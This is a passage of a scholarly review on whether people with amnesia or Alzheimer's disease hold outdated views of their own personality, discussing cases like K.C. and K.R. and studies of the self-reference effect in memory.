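Her memory of him is a more serious difficulty, because she was describing his personality from more than ten years earlier. If she exaggerated how wild he had been, his ratings would match her account of the past poorly even if he was still describing his past self. Garland and colleagues also relied on recollection. In Chiriboga and colleagues' study of parents with Alzheimer's disease, children rated the parent's past and present personality as more alike when the parent had declined less. This is some evidence that informants remember real differences,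 because informants who simply idealised the past should have reported a large change in every parent.

But idealisation could produce the pattern in Garland's group even if the patients remembered nothing about their former personalities. Healthy people tend to see themselves more favourably than others see them. A patient with a good opinion of himself might give himself an average of 4.2 out of 5 on desirable traits. His wife, who finds him difficult to live with, might give him 3.1, but give the man she married 4.0 because she misses him. The patient's self-rating would then be 1.1 points from her rating of him now and only 0.2 from her rating of his former self, without his using any knowledge of what he used to be like.

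Traits that changed for the better, or neutrally, could help show whether a patient is stuck in the past or choosing flattering answers. A patient who had become kinder would still rate himself as less kind if he were stuck in the past, but not if he were choosing flattering answers. Flattery is a poor explanation of K.C.'s ratings, since a man choosing attractive words would probably call himself outgoing. A second informant could show whether an informant's low rating of a patient reflects a strained relationship more than the patient's personality. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012), for instance, includes personality ratings of patient R, a man with severe amnesia, from both his mother and his sister.

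Amnesia can also change how a person behaves without changing their temperament. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* reports close relatives' ratings of changes in five patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides, and the largest changes included becoming easily overwhelmed and becoming dependent. A man who can't remember whether he has paid the gas bill has to ask his wife, and she may well come to see him as dependent. He remembers none of the times he asked, so he may still think that he manages his own affairs. His self-rating would then be out of date, but the change he had failed to learn about would be a result of his amnesia, not of a change in temperament.

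### Learning about oneself without remembering the events

If K.C. did learn about his new personality, he must have formed a general opinion of himself from particular events. Ruby (2013), in *What would be the benefits of a collaboration between psychoanalysis and cognitive neuroscience?*, argues that he most likely used memories of events that he could not consciously recall. On this view, a dinner at which K.C. said almost nothing would have left a trace in his memory even though he could never recall it, and many such traces could have led him to think of himself as reserved.

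Ruby accepts that Klein's priming experiments bear on how people answer questions about their traits, but objects that unconscious memories could still play a role earlier, when people form the opinions they later use to answer. This distinction is fair, because a person could form an opinion from old events and later retrieve only the opinion, and the priming experiments wouldn't detect the memories' earlier role.

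She also gives evidence that memories can last without conscious access. In one experiment, pictures seen for a few seconds still primed people's responses 17 years later, even in those who did not remember taking part. She cites a woman in Lyon who woke from a general anaesthetic in 2010 and recalled an assault from 1973 that she had not remembered before. Neither example shows that such memories shape people's opinions of their own character, and neither concerns a patient with K.C.'s brain damage.

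Research on amnesia offers closer support. *Memory as Social Glue* notes that amnesic patients can learn whether a new person is associated with good or bad outcomes, and that they often seem to grow more comfortable with people they meet repeatedly. Events they can't recollect evidently still affect them. But feeling at ease with a nurse is much simpler than concluding that one has become a reserved person.

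Klein replied to Ruby in the same year, arguing that people update their opinions of someone's traits while they observe the behaviour, without having to recall past events. This fits Tulving's theory that information enters semantic memory as a person first processes it, without having to pass through episodic memory. K.C. could keep something in mind for about a minute. During the dinner he could have noticed that he was being quiet, and that thought could have slightly strengthened a general belief about himself before he forgot the dinner.

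Klein's evidence for this is the experiment in which students read about Bob. He adds that a computer presented the acts during the experiment, so the students had little opportunity to draw on older memories. However, they could have drawn on memories of acts they had just read about. The students also had normal memory and never saw Bob's character change, so the experiment makes Klein's account plausible for K.C. but doesn't directly test it.

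Klein also argues from a comparison of two patients. K.R., whose self-ratings were out of date, had great difficulty adding anything to semantic memory, whereas he describes K.C.'s semantic memory as essentially uncompromised. If updating self-knowledge depends on semantic memory, K.C. should be able to do it and K.R. should not. But K.C.'s advantage was mainly in knowledge from before his accident. He was poor at learning new facts, as his score for recent life suggests, though he could clearly learn some. K.R. also had dementia, which could have kept her from recognising her changed behaviour for reasons other than her difficulty with semantic memory.

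Klein also objects that Ruby's hypothesis would need to explain why people form summaries in some situations but not in others. In his own model, this depends on how much relevant behaviour a person has seen. The objection doesn't count heavily against Ruby's hypothesis, because seeing more behaviour would also leave more unconscious memories to build a summary from. Klein does not rule out a role for such memories.

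On Klein's account, the findings from K.C. and from Garland's patients may be compatible. Garland and colleagues' conclusion is about declarative memory, which includes semantic as well as episodic memory, so a patient who could still learn facts slowly might update their knowledge of their own personality, while one who learned almost nothing would not. Researchers could test this by teaching such patients new sentences over several months, as Tulving did with K.C., and seeing whether the better learners described their current personalities more accurately.

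### Developmental amnesia

People who have had amnesia since infancy show more clearly that semantic learning about oneself can continue without normal episodic memory. H.C. is a 23-year-old woman who was probably deprived of oxygen at a week old. Her hippocampus is abnormally small on both sides, and she never developed normal episodic memory. Her semantic memory is normal, however, and she completed high school and a year of college.

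H.C. answered a questionnaire about her close relationships herself, and her mother and fiancé gave similar answers. She had therefore kept up with a social life that had changed a good deal because she had met her fiancé. For K.C. and D.A., the researchers used answers from relatives.

Halilova (2019) asked H.C. about her personality in the past, present and future. Like healthy women of her age, H.C. reported that her personality had changed more over the past five years than she expected it to over the next five. She evidently thinks her personality changes, even though she cannot relive the years in which it did. However, she might share the common belief that people settle down as they get older. Her answers would be stronger evidence that she had updated her self-knowledge if someone who knew her well had described the same changes.

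Klein also cites Picard and colleagues (2013), who used two cases of developmental amnesia to argue that different parts of memory for the self can work independently. Such cases are an imperfect guide to K.C., whose hippocampus was damaged in adulthood. A child who grows up with a damaged hippocampus has years to develop other ways of learning while the brain is still maturing.

### Sensing a new personality

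K.C. might not have needed to learn that his personality had changed in order to rate it accurately. If he judged his traits by introspective computation, he could have imagined a party, noticed that he felt no urge to talk to anyone, and concluded that he was reserved. His ratings would then follow his present personality, and he could have given the same ones ten days after his accident as ten years later.

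K.C. also meets one of Juskenaite and colleagues' conditions for introspective computation, which is understanding how other people would judge one's behaviour. He performed normally on tests of inferring other people's thoughts and feelings. But introspective computation can't explain how he knew that he used to be outgoing, so he must have had at least some stored knowledge of his traits.

Garland's patients are harder to explain this way. If their inclinations had changed along with their behaviour, they should have been able to sense the change too. Perhaps some of them felt the new inclination but judged it differently from their caregivers. Alternatively, the patient who keeps asking about the gas bill may still feel inclined to solve a problem alone when he imagines facing one. Without a record of what usually happens next, he would not know that he ends up asking for help.

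Patients who work out their traits by introspection should therefore notice more readily that they have become irritable or shy than that they have become unreliable. Comparing self-ratings trait by trait could test this, but an overall measure of agreement would hide any such difference between traits.

### Testing patients soon after a change

K.C.'s ratings came too late to distinguish learning from sensing. None of the patients described here has taken the test that Juskenaite and colleagues proposed, in which patients rate themselves shortly after a change. W.J. rated herself five days after her injury, but her personality had changed between high school and college, before the injury, when her memory was normal. Five years after the proposal, Garland and colleagues compared patients' self-ratings with their premorbid personality. But they found their patients in a neurological registry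 and followed them for a year, so they tested whether self-ratings stay the same, not what patients believe in the first days after a change.

Repeating the ratings over the following months would make the proposed test more useful. A patient who had to learn about his new personality should describe the old one at first and then gradually move towards the new one. This shift would not decide between Klein and Ruby, because both expect K.C. to have learned from experience. They disagree about whether he needed lasting traces of the events to do so.

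Timing is also a problem for the test, because a week after an injury no one, including a man's wife, can tell whether he has become a quiet person or is just tired and frightened. Researchers could collect his ratings in the first days, wait several months for hers, and then use only the traits on which the change had lasted.

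## Alzheimer's patients who describe the person they used to be

*Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer's Dementia* (Klein, Cosmides and Costabile, 2003) describes K.R., who had worked as a high school guidance counsellor for 35 years. In 2000 doctors diagnosed her with Alzheimer's disease and she moved into assisted living, where Klein and his colleagues tested her when she was 76. She scored 9 out of 30 on a common dementia test, on which scores below 23 are abnormal, and could not draw a clock face from memory. Her family said that her personality had changed dramatically as the disease progressed, but K.R. seemed unaware of this.

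### K.R.'s ratings of herself and others

Klein and colleagues gave K.R. a list of traits and asked her whether each described her, yes or no. They repeated the test two weeks later. Her daughter and a caregiver at the home judged her on the same traits, and her daughter and son-in-law also judged what she had been like before the disease. K.R. then rated her daughter and the caregiver, who also rated themselves.

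| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| K.R.'s self-ratings, two weeks apart | .86 |
| K.R.'s self-ratings and her daughter's view of her now | .31 |
| K.R.'s self-ratings and her caregiver's view of her now | −.11 |
| K.R.'s self-ratings and her daughter's view of her before the disease | .59 |
| K.R.'s self-ratings and her son-in-law's view of her before the disease | .79 |
| K.R.'s ratings of her daughter and the daughter's self-ratings | .65 |
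| K.R.'s ratings of her caregiver, two weeks apart | .34 |
| K.R.'s ratings of her caregiver and his self-ratings | .18 |

K.R. had a very stable view of herself, but the people around her did not share it. Poor judgment by the caregiver does not explain the disagreement, because his ratings of two healthy residents correlated .72 and .53 with their self-ratings. K.R.'s self-ratings agreed much better with her family's memories of her.

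The researchers reasoned that if K.R. had kept her old knowledge of people's personalities but could no longer add to it, she should know her daughter's personality but not that of the caregiver, whom she had met after the disease began. The results matched this prediction. Old age couldn't explain her trouble with the caregiver, because two healthy women of about her age, who lived in the same home and had known him for about as long, gave ratings of his personality that correlated .73 and .68 with his own.

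Klein and colleagues conclude that the disease had spared K.R.'s store of personality knowledge but damaged the process that updates it. The retest correlations support this. K.R. had a settled but outdated opinion of herself, whereas she seemed to have no settled opinion of the caregiver, as one would expect if she had never stored anything about his personality.

They also suggest that K.R. had lost the specialised process for learning about personality that they had inferred from R.J.'s case. But her case can be explained without such a specific loss. She could not recall what she had been thinking moments before, so she would probably have struggled to learn any new fact about the caregiver.

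The evidence that K.R. was describing her former self is also less precise than the table suggests. Only her daughter rated her for both periods, so the fairest comparison is between the daughter's correlations with K.R.'s self-ratings, which were .31 for her present personality and .59 for her past one. Klein and colleagues report that the .31 was not significant, by a margin that implies a list of fewer than thirty traits. With 24 traits, its 95 per cent interval would run from −.11 to .63, which includes .59. The son-in-law's correlation of .79 for her past personality strengthens the case, but he did not rate her present personality, so we can't tell whether his ratings of it would have matched hers less closely.

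K.R. might also have been choosing flattering words, which would match her family's memories of her better than their view of her now. If she had done this for everyone, her ratings of the caregiver should have been repeatable too. They weren't, but she could still have flattered only herself.

K.R. had a definite sense of self, even though clinicians and families often describe people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease as having lost theirs. Her sense of self seemed to belong to an earlier time. Klein and colleagues conclude that a patient like her who denies being irritable may be sincerely describing the even-tempered person she used to be.

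### Early Alzheimer's disease, trait by trait

If K.R. is typical, other patients' descriptions of themselves should also match their relatives' account of their past personalities wherever those personalities have changed. Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues (2005), in *Self awareness and personality change in dementia*, tested this in 10 people with early Alzheimer's disease. They also tested 11 healthy older people and 12 people with a form of frontotemporal dementia that damages the front of the brain and often changes personality before it seriously affects memory.

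Everyone described their current personality on a questionnaire that measures eight qualities. A close relative completed it twice, once for the person's current personality and once for their personality before the disease. Scores are standardized so that the general population averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The table gives the average differences for the Alzheimer's patients. A positive number in the last two columns means that patients rated themselves higher than their relatives did.

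| Quality | Change reported by relatives | Self-rating minus relatives' present rating | Self-rating minus relatives' past rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | −16.9 | 6.1 | −10.8 |
| Submissive | 12.8 | −12.3 | 0.5 |
| Outgoing | −8.1 | 8.8 | 0.7 |
| Unassuming | 6.8 | −9.5 | −2.7 |
| Introverted | 6.7 | −3.1 | 3.6 |
| Cold-hearted | −6.0 | 0.3 | −5.7 |
| Arrogant | −2.7 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| Warm | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

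The patients' views of themselves seemed out of date on some qualities but not others. According to their relatives, they had become much more submissive and less outgoing, yet they rated themselves almost exactly as their relatives remembered them from before these changes. These were the two qualities on which they were significantly less accurate than healthy people. Rankin and colleagues conclude that the patients had failed to update their view of themselves on these qualities.

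However, the patients rated their own cold-heartedness much as their relatives rated it in the present, although the relatives thought this trait had changed too. On dominance, which had changed the most, the patients' self-ratings were about two thirds of the way from their relatives' ratings of the past to those of the present. If the patients' whole self-image had stopped changing before the disease, their self-ratings should have matched the past on these traits as well.

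The result for dominance is especially odd because the questionnaire treats dominant and submissive as opposites. The patients apparently accepted that they had become less assertive but not that they had become more submissive. Perhaps it is easier to admit losing an admirable quality than gaining an unflattering one. That would reflect how patients judged themselves rather than what they remembered. But they rated themselves as more arrogant than their relatives rated them, so they can't simply have been choosing flattering answers.

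These details are uncertain because there were only ten patients, and the differences between their self-ratings and their relatives' ratings of their present personality varied widely. The 95 per cent intervals around the average differences extend between 7 and 12 points either way. Large differences in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. On cold-heartedness, the average difference was only 0.3 points, but the standard deviation was about 10, so some patients must have rated themselves much colder than their relatives did, and others much warmer.

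### Larger groups and other methods

Other group studies have tested more patients, but most lack one of the ratings needed to detect an outdated self-image. Ruby, Collette and colleagues (2008), in *Perspective taking to assess self-personality*, studied 14 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy older people. Each participant judged 40 adjectives in four ways:

- how well the adjective described them
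- how well it described a relative or friend
- how well that person would say it described the participant
- how well that person would say it described themselves.

The researchers reduced the answers to yes or no and counted how often they matched the other person's own answers. When patients described themselves, the median agreement was 44 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the healthy group. This difference could have been due to chance. The patients were significantly worse than the healthy group at predicting the other person's answers, with 44 per cent agreement compared with 51 per cent.

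If everyone said yes to about half the adjectives, chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, so even healthy people may have shown little or no agreement beyond chance with those who knew them well. If so, a disease could hardly make agreement worse. The relatives also rated only the patients' current personalities, so the study can't show whether the patients were describing their former selves.

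When judging themselves, the patients relied more than the healthy older people on a region towards the back of the brain that earlier studies had linked to a feeling of familiarity. Ruby and colleagues suggest that patients judge a trait by whether it feels familiar, without recalling any events. A description that has been true for decades might well feel more familiar than one that became true only recently. This would explain an outdated self-image, but the scans can't establish that patients judge traits this way, because the region may be active for other reasons.

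In *Sense of identity in advanced Alzheimer's dementia* (2013), Eustache and colleagues tested 16 patients with mild to severe disease and 16 healthy people from the same institution. The patients' sense of identity was broadly preserved, and their answers stayed consistent over two weeks. Some features of their answers differed from the healthy group's, which the researchers took as a sign that the patients might be unable to update their self-knowledge, probably because of their poor episodic memory. So K.R.'s stability is not unique, even among people with advanced disease, but stable answers alone can't show that a self-image is outdated.

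*Dorsomedial prefrontal metabolism and unawareness of current characteristics of personality traits* (Jedidi, Feyers and colleagues, 2014) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that patients rely on an outdated self-image. It compared 37 patients with healthy people and found that, as a group, the patients were unaware of aspects of their current personality. Juskenaite and colleagues report that the patients' self-ratings differed significantly from their relatives' ratings of both their present and their past personality. The patients also reported about as much change in themselves over the previous ten years as the healthy people did. Juskenaite and colleagues infer that the patients were probably not relying on stored knowledge of their former selves.

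This rules out a self-image that matches relatives' memories of the distant past, but not one that stopped changing when the disease took hold. Someone diagnosed two years ago may have kept track of changes in her personality for most of the previous decade. She would know that she had mellowed since her sixties but not that she had become suspicious since the diagnosis. If her husband described her as she is now and as she was ten years ago, her self-ratings would match neither description. In their summary, Juskenaite and colleagues say that the patients knew of their long-term changes but not of the recent, more dramatic ones, which fits this possibility. To test it, researchers would have to ask relatives to describe the patient at several points in the past.

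A related result suggests that patients may know how they behave now without using that knowledge to judge their traits. Feyers, Bastin and Jaspar found that patients could no longer assess their current personality accurately but still knew how they react in social situations. For example, a woman might know that she now leaves parties early and still call herself sociable.

Tolea and Galvin come closest to denying that patients' self-images are outdated. They studied 79 clinic patients, just over half of whom had dementia, and their caregivers, and found only moderate agreement between the two groups' ratings of the patients' personalities. They suggest that patients describe themselves as they currently are, and that these descriptions change as the disease progresses. The caregivers rated the patients as more extraverted than the patients rated themselves, which could mean that the patients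 had noticed becoming quieter while their caregivers were still describing their lifelong personalities. But the caregivers also rated the patients as less agreeable and more neurotic, which looks more like a description of someone who is already ill. The study doesn't settle whether the patients' self-images were outdated, because the caregivers did not rate the patients' past and present personalities separately.

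In the more recent *Personality traits and disorders in Alzheimer's disease* (Henriques‐Calado, 2023), 44 women with the disease described their current personalities, and 40 informants described what the patients had been like before it. The informants did not rate the patients' current personalities, so agreement between the two sets of descriptions could mean either that the patients' self-image was outdated or that their personalities had not changed.

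### Failed updating and failed judgement

Anosognosia is a patient's unawareness of their own symptoms. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) reviews one explanation of it in Alzheimer's disease, the "petrified self". According to this hypothesis, memory loss stops patients from updating what they know about their own performance, so they rely on older knowledge of their abilities. A retired accountant might still believe he manages the household bills well because he remembers doing so for forty years but has forgotten last month's mistakes.

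The hypothesis was originally about abilities, but K.R.'s case suggests it might also apply to traits. Memory loss could have a similar effect on both, since someone who forgets each recent outburst has little reason to think she has become short-tempered. Garland's seven amnesic patients provide some support, because their self-ratings also seemed out of date although they did not have Alzheimer's disease. Outdated self-ratings may therefore not require general mental decline.

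The main alternative is that patients cannot properly judge their current behaviour, however much of it they remember. *Unawareness of Illness in Neurological Disorders* describes research that traces unawareness to changes in the prefrontal cortex and to problems with executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and monitor their actions. Ruby and colleagues give the example of a rude man, who has to notice that he embarrasses other people to recognise that he is rude. If he can no longer work out what they are thinking, he could remember a whole conversation and still not realise that he had been rude.

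Juskenaite and colleagues apply this explanation to K.R., assuming that she relied on introspective computation because her memory was so poor. In their preferred account, she could sense her new inclinations but could not appreciate their consequences, so she did not see them as faults. They also consider whether her personality was fluctuating and her symptoms happened to be absent when she was tested. This is harder to reconcile with her retest correlation of .86, since her symptoms would have had to be absent both times.

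People with frontotemporal dementia usually have no major memory problems at first but are often completely unaware of dramatic changes in their personalities. People with early Alzheimer's disease have much worse memories yet judge themselves more accurately. In Rankin and colleagues' study, the self-ratings of people with frontotemporal dementia matched their relatives' ratings of their past personalities better than ratings of their present ones on six of the eight qualities. Memory loss therefore can't be the only reason people describe their former selves.

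Supporters of the petrified self can reply that different diseases may produce an outdated self-image in different ways. Someone with frontotemporal dementia might fail to update it because he doesn't recognise his behaviour as cold, and someone with Alzheimer's disease because she has forgotten how she behaved. Rankin and colleagues describe both groups as failing to update. The phrase "failed updating" can therefore describe the result without explaining its cause, and poor judgement may be one of the causes.

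It is also unclear why poor judgement should lead someone to describe her former personality in particular. Juskenaite and colleagues can answer that these changes are mostly for the worse, so a person who doesn't recognise her new faults will sound like her old self. This explains a woman who has become rude, but it works less well for a neutral change such as becoming quieter, which she could describe correctly without recognising a fault. Yet the Alzheimer's patients in Rankin and colleagues' study still described themselves as about as outgoing as they used to be.

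K.R.'s failure to learn the caregiver's personality fits either explanation, so it is not strong evidence for failed updating. She could not use her own inclinations to judge him, so even Juskenaite and colleagues would expect her to rely on memory. Her knowledge of her daughter could likewise come from before the disease.

Jedidi and colleagues' results support the judgement explanation more directly. They found that patients' difficulty seeing themselves from another person's perspective mainly explained their unawareness of their current personality. The Université de Liège's own account of the research, *Self-unconsciousness* (2013), illustrates this kind of perspective-taking with a man who can say that his wife thinks he is an angry person. Jedidi and colleagues also found that patients who were less aware of their personality tended to have lower activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal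 cortex, the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex.

But taking someone else's perspective also depends on memory. A man who has forgotten his wife's recent complaints may predict the opinion she held of him ten years ago. He would do badly on a test of perspective-taking even if he could still reason normally about what she thinks. Poor perspective-taking and unawareness could therefore be correlated partly because a failure to update old beliefs causes both.

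Experiments on how patients judge their own performance on tasks give some support to the memory explanation. According to *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer’s Disease*, patients tend to judge other people's performance more accurately than their own. If they had lost the general ability to evaluate performance, they would have difficulty judging both. But a poor score is easier to recognise than rudeness, so we may learn little about traits from these experiments.

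Patients' self-images can also change during the disease. Juskenaite and colleagues cite research in which people with early Alzheimer's disease who were still aware of their symptoms described their traits more negatively than healthy people did. In another study, patients with moderate or advanced disease had a relatively positive view of themselves. Some patients may therefore update their self-images at first, then lose the ability or stop recognising their problems. Memory and judgement both get worse as the disease progresses, so we can't tell which is responsible for the change.

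Poor memory and poor judgement may both contribute. *Neural correlates of impaired cognitive processes underlying self-unawareness in Alzheimer's disease*, a 2024 review, attributes unawareness to failures in several processes, including finding information about oneself and updating it. Researchers could try to separate memory from judgement by having a daughter describe several of her mother's recent outbursts, then asking the mother to rate her own temper before she forgot them. If poor memory were the main problem, she should rate herself as more irritable than she usually does, then return to her old answer later. If she still thought the outbursts were reasonable, she might not change her rating. She might also just defer to her daughter, so the researchers would need to check whether she accepted false descriptions as readily.

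## Better memory for words about oneself in patients with memory disorders

People tend to remember a word better after deciding whether it describes them than after deciding what it means. This self-reference effect can help researchers study a patient's self-knowledge without relying on a relative's ratings. If a patient still has a working concept of himself, relating a word to it should help him remember the word, even if his memory is poor. If that concept has faded, the advantage should shrink or disappear.

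### The original experiment

Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker (1977), in *Self-Reference and the Encoding of Personal Information*, showed 32 students 40 adjectives. Before each word, the students saw one of four yes-or-no questions: whether the word was in big letters, rhymed with another word, meant the same as another word, or described them. They then had three minutes to write down as many of the adjectives as they could, a test they had not expected.

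The students recalled 30 per cent of the words they had compared with themselves, 13 per cent of those they had judged for meaning, 7 per cent for rhyme and 3 per cent for size. Judgements about the self took slightly longer than judgements about meaning (2.9 seconds against 2.6), but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because slower judgements within each task did not lead to better recall. In a second experiment, 27 students judged whether words were meaningful to them instead of matching synonyms. They recalled 19 per cent of those words and 32 per cent of those they had compared with themselves.

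Rogers and colleagues concluded that the self works as a schema, an organised summary of a person's past experience of himself, which gives a new word many connections to existing knowledge. But the schema doesn't have to be accurate to help memory. After the researchers adjusted for how often each student answered yes, the students recalled 30 per cent of the words they had accepted as descriptions of themselves and 29 per cent of those they had rejected. The benefit seemed to come from comparing the word with oneself, whatever the answer. Someone who wrongly thinks he is modest could therefore remember the word *modest* as well as someone who is.

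### How large the effect is and what causes it

Symons and Johnson (1997), in *The Self-Reference Effect in Memory*, combined 129 comparisons between self-reference and other tasks. They expressed each result in standard deviations:

*d* = (mean memory score after self-reference − mean after the other task) / pooled standard deviation

The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score after self-reference is higher than about 69 per cent of scores after the other task. The size of the effect depended heavily on the other task.

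| Self-reference compared with | Number of comparisons | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All other tasks | 129 | 0.50 |
| Judging a word's meaning or similar | 60 | 0.65 |
| Relating the word to another person | 69 | 0.35 |
| Relating it to someone close, such as one's mother | 17 | 0.20 |
| Rating how desirable a trait is | 5 | 0.16 |

Symons and Johnson attribute the effect to two ordinary memory processes: elaboration, which is thinking about an individual word in detail and connecting it with other knowledge, and organisation, which is grouping words together, for example as "words that suit me" and "words that don't". When the comparison task encouraged both processes, the advantage of self-reference fell to 0.29.

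An earlier experiment by Klein and Loftus compared self-reference with an elaboration task and an organising task. When the words on a list were related, self-reference helped memory as much as the elaboration task and more than the organising task. When the words were unrelated, it helped as much as the organising task and more than the elaboration task. Self-reference apparently added elaboration when the words were already related and organisation when they were not.

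If this is right, the effect depends on rich, well-used knowledge, and knowledge of a close friend could work almost as well. In *Is Self Special?*, Gillihan and Farah reviewed the wider evidence that the mind processes the self in a special way and judged many of the claims premature. However, *The self-specificity of the incidental self-reference effect* (Kim and Philipps, 2026) suggests that familiarity isn't enough. People remembered words paired with themselves better than words paired with someone close to them, even though they rated that person as equally familiar.

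Patients can also show the effect without judging traits. In *Motivated semantic control*, ten people with semantic aphasia, who have difficulty controlling how they use their knowledge of meanings, recognised pictures assigned to them better than pictures assigned to someone else. A patient could show this advantage if he knew only which pictures were his. A test of trait self-knowledge must at least have the patient compare trait words with himself.

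### Patients with amnesia and other memory problems

The most direct evidence from amnesia comes from *Self-referential processing is distinct from semantic elaboration* (2013), a study of G.A., a severely amnesic patient who also had trouble with semantic knowledge. G.A. linked items either with himself or with a familiar person. In one experiment he decided who owned each item, and in the other he evaluated himself. In both, he remembered the items linked with himself better, and his pattern of memory resembled that of healthy people.

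G.A. then sorted items by meaning or judged their physical size. Healthy people remembered items better after sorting them by meaning, but this helped G.A. very little. The researchers concluded that self-reference had helped him in some way other than semantic elaboration. Alternatively, his knowledge of himself may have been better preserved than his knowledge of other things. Elaboration could then still explain the benefit, because he would have had more to connect a word with when it concerned him.

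Matthew Grilli and Elizabeth Glisky studied whether patients could improve their memory by deliberately thinking about themselves. In *The Self-Imagination Effect* (Grilli and Glisky, 2011), 16 people with memory problems after neurological damage tried to learn pairs of words in four ways. They formed a visual image, thought about the words' meanings, imagined an event involving another person, or imagined an event from their own perspective. When they later saw one word of a pair, they recalled the other best if they had imagined an event from their own perspective. This advantage lasted at least 30 minutes and did not depend on how well a patient's memory worked overall.

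This result is stronger than it might appear, because the patients knew they had to learn the words. Symons and Johnson found that when people expected a test, self-reference was on average no better than relating words to another person (*d* = 0.02). It was also no better in earlier experiments that used mental images (*d* = −0.01). Imagining an event from one's own perspective may therefore involve something that those image tasks did not, though the results could also differ because the patients differed from the people in those experiments.

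A later study by Grilli and Glisky, *Imagining a Better Memory*, is closer to the subject of personality because participants learned trait adjectives. They then had to recall them without cues, which is particularly hard for people with poor memory. *Self-Imagination Can Enhance Memory in Healthy and Memory-Impaired Individuals*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the study used five lists of 24 adjectives and five strategies. Self-imagination worked best for both patients and healthy people. Memory Key's *Self-imagination helps memory in both healthy and memory-impaired* (2012) adds that the patients were 15 people with acquired brain injury, and that strategies drawing on the self-schema worked better than those drawing on episodic memory.

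We would expect this if the patients had kept general knowledge of themselves but lost access to many particular events. But it doesn't show how they know their traits. A patient who imagines himself being generous might be using a stored trait summary or introspective computation, and either could make the word *generous* easier to remember. The patients also had a range of memory problems, so we can't infer from the group results whether someone like K.C., who had trouble imagining events at all, would benefit.

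### Alzheimer's disease

In *Self-Reference Effect and Autonoetic Consciousness in Alzheimer Disease*, Kalenzaga, Bugaïska and Clarys (2012) tested 22 Alzheimer's patients and 18 healthy people from nursing homes. The patients averaged 18 out of 30 on a common dementia test, and the healthy group 28. Participants defined 15 trait adjectives and rated how well another 15 described them, knowing that a memory test would follow. They then tried to pick out these 30 words from a list of 60. The patients took the memory test after one minute and the healthy group after ten, to keep it from being too hard for one group or too easy for the other.

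The patients recognised fewer words, but self-reference helped both groups about equally. Participants also reported whether they remembered encountering a word or just knew it had been there. The researchers counted a "remember" answer only if the participant could correctly say what they had done with the word and what it had brought to mind. This matters because, as Paff, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out, recognising a word doesn't show that someone linked it with themselves. They also have to remember the context in which they encountered it.

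On this stricter measure, self-reference reliably helped the patients only with negative words, whereas it helped the healthy group with positive and neutral ones. Kalenzaga and colleagues suggest that emotion brings out what remains of the patients' sense of self. However, each task included only five words of each kind, and the patients' benefit for positive words narrowly missed significance (*p* = .08), so the study may have been too small to detect weaker benefits.

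The study's design may also have favoured self-reference. Participants appear to have defined their 15 words first and rated themselves on the others afterwards, so the self-related words would have been fresher when the patients took the test a minute later. The researchers also compared self-reference with defining words rather than with judging another person, so thinking about any familiar person might have produced some of the same advantage.

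The patients rated themselves slightly more favorably than the healthy group rated themselves, averaging 31 out of 40 for positive traits and 12 for negative ones. No relative checked these ratings. K.R.'s self-image was out of date but very stable, and a patient like her could use it to remember words as well as someone with an accurate one.

### S.G., who lost his past but could still learn

S.G., the patient who was unusually unsure of his traits, was a 43-year-old painter when his heart stopped. At first he couldn't recall any event from his life or say where he lived. He soon relearned that he was married with two daughters, but in a later interview he could describe only two events, one from childhood and one from the past year. He spoke of "being born again, a new me". He could still learn, although his recall of a short prose passage was only just within the normal range.

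S.G.'s case is therefore a useful test of whether the self-reference effect depends on remembering one's past. Stendardi and colleagues asked him to rate how well adjectives described himself now, himself in ten years, the Italian television presenter Gerry Scotti now, and Scotti in ten years, with a different set of adjectives for each. For a fifth set, he judged whether each word was positive or negative. About 15 minutes later, they unexpectedly tested whether he could recognise these 90 words among 90 new ones.

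Ten healthy men took the same tests, as did A.T. and M.R., two stroke patients who had weak memory for new material but normal memory of their past. A.T. and M.R. were compared with a separate group of ten healthy controls. The score in the table is the proportion of old words recognised minus the proportion of new words wrongly accepted, so guessing should give a score of about zero.

| What the person judged | S.G. | S.G.'s controls | A.T. | M.R. | A.T. and M.R.'s controls |
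|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Himself now | .04 | .54 | .10 | −.02 | .46 |
| The presenter now | .10 | .26 | −.12 | −.19 | .29 |
| Himself in ten years | −.12 | .45 | .32 | −.08 | .44 |
| The presenter in ten years | .04 | .27 | −.01 | −.13 | .24 |
| Whether the word was positive | −.01 | .44 | −.01 | −.02 | .42 |

The healthy men remembered words about themselves much better than words about the presenter, but S.G. did not. Stendardi and colleagues conclude that losing his past had weakened his self-schema. They argue that neither brain damage nor poor memory in general explains his result, since A.T. and M.R. both showed a normal-sized advantage for words about themselves.

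The scores are too low to firmly support better memory for words about oneself. S.G. scored close to chance in every condition, including the one that involved no person. If he remembered almost nothing, he could hardly have remembered words about himself better than other words. With 18 words per condition, his scores for himself now and the presenter now differ by a single word. M.R.'s supposedly normal effect is also odd, because he scored below zero for both himself and the presenter. Only A.T.'s score of .32 for his future self clearly shows a patient with poor memory benefiting from self-reference.

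The statistical evidence is modest too. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which gave p = .04 for the difference between S.G.'s present-self effect and that of his controls. A two-tailed test would give about .09. The future-self result is stronger and would remain significant.

The type of test probably isn't the cause. *An online paradigm for exploring the self-reference effect* notes that the effect can be weaker when people recognise words than when they recall them. But Symons and Johnson's analysis found this only when the comparison task concerned meaning. When it concerned another person, as it did here, the effect was larger in recognition tests (average *d* = 0.50).

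Poor attention may also have contributed to S.G.'s result. Wong, Navangul and colleagues (2024) found in *The role of attention in the emergence of the evaluative and incidental self-reference effects* that dividing people's attention while they studied words reduced the effect, and S.G. was a little slow on a test of divided attention. But M.R. did worse on that test, so if his effect was real, poor attention probably doesn't fully explain S.G.'s result.

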